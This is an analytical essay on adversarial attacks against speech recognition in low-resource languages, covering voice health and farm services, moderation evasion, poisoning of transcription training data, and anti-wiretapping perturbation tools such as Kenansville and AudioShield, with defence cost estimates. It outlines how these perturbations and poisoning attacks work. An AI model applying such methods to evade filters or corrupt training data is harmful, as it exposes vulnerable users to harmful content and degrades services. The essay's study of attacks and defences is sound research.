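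Companies also choose which languages to support by expected use. According to TechCabal's *Nigerian AI startup Intron expands speech recognition platform to 57 languages* (2026), commercial demand guided which languages the speech company Intron added. Languages with the least data will tend to be added last, and until then attackers have very little to gain from targeting them.

But this objection is getting weaker, because developers are now building services for people who have no good alternative to speech. *Recognizing Every Voice* (2025), which concerns rural Bhojpuri-speaking women, points out that people with low literacy rely on speech to reach services. Users who can't read may never find out that a wrong transcript caused a strange answer, whereas a reader might notice the error and type a correction.

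Moore and colleagues describe KasaHealth, a live application that answers spoken questions about puberty, contraception and HIV in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. Fifty people tested it in May 2026, and 70% rated the transcription good or excellent. Of the original testers, 92% said they would recommend the service, but 16 of the 17 ratings for Ewe were negative. In Nigeria, a hospital in Enugu has begun transcribing consultations held mostly in Igbo, according to iAfrica's *Intron's Sahara v2.5 Handles Mid-Sentence Language Switching*. The doctor edits the draft, so a literate professional can still catch errors.

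**Voice services for people who do not read.** FormBharo is a phone agent that enrols low-income mothers in a maternal health programme run by the Indian charity ARMMAN. It is a pilot and uses Hindi, which is not a low-resource language, but it provides the most detailed evidence of how recognition errors affect such a service. Certain answers are compulsory, and the agent ends the call if it can't get a valid district or stage of pregnancy after a few attempts.

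Financial Express' *Giving AI a rural voice* reports that a Maharashtra government service has reached more than 3 million farmers, who can ask it questions aloud in Marathi and regional dialects. It runs on Bhashini, a language system the Indian government provides for many public services. If those services share a recogniser, one perturbation learned against it could work on all of them.

Speech recognition for smaller languages is at an earlier stage. IFPRI, an agricultural policy institute, is developing Longa with Farm Radio International to transcribe, translate and analyse the thousands of voice messages the broadcaster receives from African farmers each week. CGIAR's *Longa, automated speech recognition for Bantu languages* mentions fine-tuning for Luganda, and the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *PROBES snapshot* calls the project an early-stage experiment.

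**Captions.** There is less evidence that speech recognition is actually used for captions. IT-Online's *Intron brings natural African language mixing to voice AI* (2026) reports that Intron's newest recogniser covers 31 African languages, including Somali and Kanuri, and can support live captions, but this doesn't establish that anyone is captioning Kanuri broadcasts. Olivier and Raj consider captions with a 45% word error rate unsatisfactory even in English.

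In audio moderation, the documented problem is weak protection for speakers of under-served languages. Lent cites research by Nigatu and Raji (2024) on people who exploit language models' poor performance in Amharic to push harmful content onto vulnerable groups in Ethiopia and elsewhere. They don't need adversarial perturbations, because using Amharic is enough to get the content past the system.

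### Ordinary failures and deliberate attacks

These services report ordinary failures. KasaHealth struggled with English health terms that have no local equivalent, and a software fault affected switching between languages. iAfrica attributes Intron's update to problems in courtrooms, call centres and hospitals, where an earlier version lost track of speakers who changed language mid-sentence.

Such errors can do a lot of damage without an attacker. Dalmia and colleagues assembled 960 simulated calls from recordings of five Hindi speakers, then measured the share of form fields the agent filled in correctly. Replacing perfect transcripts with those of a real recogniser cut this share by up to 41 percentage points. The largest drop occurred when one language model, GLM-5.1, was paired with one particular recogniser. Several other language models achieved some of their best results with the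 same recogniser's transcripts, so poor transcription can't fully explain the drop. Five other leading models lost between about 7 and 16 points, which still means wrong or missing entries on a typical 12-field form.

The deliberate attacks on recognisers in the research described above have so far been only experiments. Olivier and Raj suggest that someone could evade a hate speech filter, or alter innocent audio so that the filter flags it, but they report no actual case of either.

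The opportunity for an attack also varies between uses. A person who uploads a video can change any part of the audio file and has a clear motive to get past a filter. To disrupt a mother's enrolment call, an attacker would have to tamper with her phone or the line, or play sound near her, and would gain nothing obvious from it. Loud noise would probably be enough anyway. An uploader may not need a perturbation to evade moderation in Amharic today either, but the incentive to use one will grow if the recogniser becomes more accurate.

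Olivier and Raj also mention that if developers use Whisper to transcribe recordings for new training data, an attacker could plant altered recordings to corrupt that data. This could matter more for small languages than for English, because one hour of bad material is 0.1% of a 1,000-hour collection but 10% of a 10-hour one.

### Speakers who want to avoid transcription

Some speakers want automatic transcription of their speech to fail, and *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* argued their case in 2019. A government can't hire enough people to listen to every phone call, so it transcribes calls automatically and searches the text for keywords. A dissident who spoils the transcript avoids the search. The researchers also hope that governments will lose trust in their surveillance systems, or at least spend more on them.

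The dissident doesn't know which recogniser the government uses and can't send it test recordings. The altered speech must also survive the phone network and remain clear to the person at the other end. The researchers suggest deleting faint components from vowels, using a fixed threshold. An error in one word often spoils the next few, so they suggest altering only every second word at worst and every fifth at best. They tested this on prerecorded sentences from a collection that marks where each vowel begins and ends. On a live call, the phone would have to find the vowels itself. Spoiling the transcript doesn't hide the speaker's identity, so the researchers also attacked a speaker identification system.

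Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2020), in *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations*, considered Kenansville unsuitable for live conversation because it tailors its changes to a finished recording. They instead learned one short universal perturbation that repeats throughout a call. A small external device adds it to the speech before the sound reaches the computer, so spyware there never gets the clean version. They demonstrated it over Skype, Zoom, Slack and Google Meet, but assumed that the speaker knows which recogniser the eavesdropper uses.

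AudioShield drops that assumption. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, wanted a universal perturbation that works on unknown recognisers without covering the voice in noise. Their program works in three steps:

1. A neural network compresses the speech into a short list of numbers.
2. The program adds the same learned perturbation to that list every time.
3. A second network rebuilds the speech from the altered list and sends it to the calling software as if from a microphone.

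AudioShield uses a perturbation trained on an in-house recogniser and made to resemble the compressed form of a chosen sentence, to help it work on other recognisers. It protected more than 75% of speech on each of seven recognisers, including commercial ones from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba. The average protection rate was 87.5% in real-time tests and 69% when the sound travelled through the air.

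A Dagbani speaker who wanted this protection would probably have to use a perturbation learned in another language. This might work, since clips learned on English mute some recognisers in French and Chinese. But the networks that compress and rebuild the speech would also have to preserve Dagbani consonants well enough for a listener, which needs a separate test.

Governments have shown interest in transcribing such languages. *OpenASR21*, by Peterson, Tong and Yu, describes a 2021 evaluation that the US standards agency NIST ran with IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Teams built recognisers for conversations in 15 languages, including Somali and Pashto. When they had only ten hours of transcribed speech per language, the best word error rates ranged from 32% in Swahili to 68% in Farsi.

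The evaluation grew out of an IARPA programme for finding relevant material in large amounts of data in less-studied languages. An earlier programme, from 2012 to 2016, tested keyword search in languages with few transcripts. Intelligence agencies clearly want to search foreign speech automatically, though neither programme proves that an agency uses these recognisers to monitor Somali phone calls. Peterson and colleagues note that speech technology is reaching more native speakers of these languages.

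### How much cover a weak recogniser gives

A recogniser that misses most words gives speakers some cover without any attack. How much depends on how often they repeat themselves. Mathov and colleagues point out that a speaker has to hide the topic for the whole conversation, while the eavesdropper needs to identify it only once. If the recogniser gets each mention of a keyword right with probability $r$, and the speaker says it $k$ times, the chance of at least one correct transcription is

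$$1-(1-r)^k$$

The table applies this to a word spoken five times. The last column supposes an attack that removes 80% of the correct transcriptions.

| Recogniser | Each mention correct | At least one of five correct | The same, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | nearly 100% | 65% |
| Best Farsi result with ten hours of speech | 32% | 85% | 28% |
| Plain Whisper in Pashto | 10% | 41% | 10% |

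A recogniser that gets two words in three wrong therefore protects speakers less than one might expect. An attack helps in all three cases, but the speaker would probably still fail to hide the word from the accurate recogniser.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. A recogniser that hasn't been trained on a name may miss it every time. In OpenASR21's tests on Kazakh, Swahili and Tagalog, recognisers got more capitalised words wrong than right, and most of these errors were wrong words rather than wrong capitals. Names may therefore be harder for an eavesdropper to find than common words. But an eavesdropper can search for approximate spellings, and the Hindi results show that many words counted as wrong may be nearly right.

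### Mistranscription and false suspicion

A wrong transcript can also bring attention to someone who said nothing of interest. Suppose a fraction $p$ of calls concerns a topic that the eavesdropper is looking for. The system flags a share $h$ of those calls and a share $f$ of all the others. The chance that a flagged call really is about the topic is

$$\frac{hp}{hp+f(1-p)}$$

If a system screens a million calls for a topic that comes up in 100 of them, then with a good recogniser it might flag 90% of those 100 calls and 0.1% of the rest. That gives 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. With a poor recogniser, it might flag 50% and 1%, which gives 50 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how poor recognition can help people who discuss the topic avoid detection while putting thousands of others under suspicion.

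Mathov and colleagues expect eavesdroppers to ignore low-confidence matches, because too many false alarms make the system useless. This would spare some innocent callers but not all, since recognisers sometimes produce fluent sentences that nobody said. An untargeted attack also doesn't control which wrong words the recogniser outputs, so one of them could be a keyword.

Using the protection tool may itself arouse suspicion. Mathov and colleagues hope that so many people will use theirs that an eavesdropper can't investigate every strange transcript. That is a reasonable hope for English, but in a language with 30,000 speakers, the few altered calls would stand out, and anyone who had learned to detect the alteration would have a short list of people to suspect.

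### Better recognition serves both sides

A recogniser that lets a farmer ask about a sick cow can also transcribe the farmer's phone calls. Keeping recognisers inaccurate would be a poor way to protect privacy, because speakers would lose health information and public services every day in return for partial protection against an eavesdropper who may not exist. An eavesdropper can also train a better recogniser. *Recognizing Every Voice* used 39.4 minutes of speech from 100 women to generate 100 hours of synthetic Bhojpuri, which improved recognition. An intelligence agency can do the same, which would remove the protection without benefiting speakers.

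Developers can still limit who gets the recordings. According to iAfrica, a hospital in Port Harcourt runs Intron's model entirely offline, and customers who send audio to the company's servers can have it deleted once they receive the results. These measures prevent a health service from becoming another source of recorded conversations, though they don't stop wiretaps.

### The price of a defence

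Defending a recogniser usually makes it less accurate, and accuracy is already low for speakers of under-served languages. The simplest such defence is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to every recording. The table gives the word error rates (in per cent) that Olivier and Raj measured for Whisper base on English audiobooks.

| Noise added by the defence | No attack | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB |
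|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| Moderate | 9.6 | 21.4 | 35.6 |
| Strong | 18.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 |

Whether moderate noise is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. If a share $q$ of recordings carries the 35 dB attack, moderate noise lowers the average error rate only when

$$9.6(1-q)+35.6q < 3.4(1-q)+90.3q$$

which means that $q$ must exceed about 10%. For strong noise the threshold is about 23%. A health line almost certainly receives far fewer attacks than that, so its callers would get worse transcripts in exchange for protection that they rarely need. A moderation system has a better case for the defence, because one successful evasion can reach a large audience.

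The share of recordings that must carry an attack before smoothing reduces errors overall could be higher in a poorly served language. Mild background noise raised the error rate of Pranida and colleagues' Javanese recogniser by about 7 percentage points, and that of their more accurate Sundanese one by only 3. If smoothing added 12.4 points to the error rate instead of 6.2 and prevented the same number of errors in attacked recordings, that share would have to exceed 18%. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors smoothing adds in a low-resource language. Olivier and Raj also warn that smoothing's guarantees cover only perturbations of limited size, so an attack that changes the sound more could get around it.

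A voice service can use simple rules to catch some errors without adding noise to anyone's speech, whether the cause is an attacker, a bad line or an unfamiliar accent. FormBharo checks that a phone number has ten digits and that a birth date is in the past, and asks again if the answer fails. Dalmia and colleagues found that such rules helped recover from many mistakes made by the language models. A ten-digit number with one wrong digit would still pass, so the service should also read important answers back to callers who can't check them on a screen.

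Making recognisers more resistant to attack also helps eavesdroppers. If developers published a Somali recogniser trained to withstand perturbations, a clinic could use it to resist sabotage, but a government could also use it to transcribe callers who were relying on AudioShield to avoid transcription.
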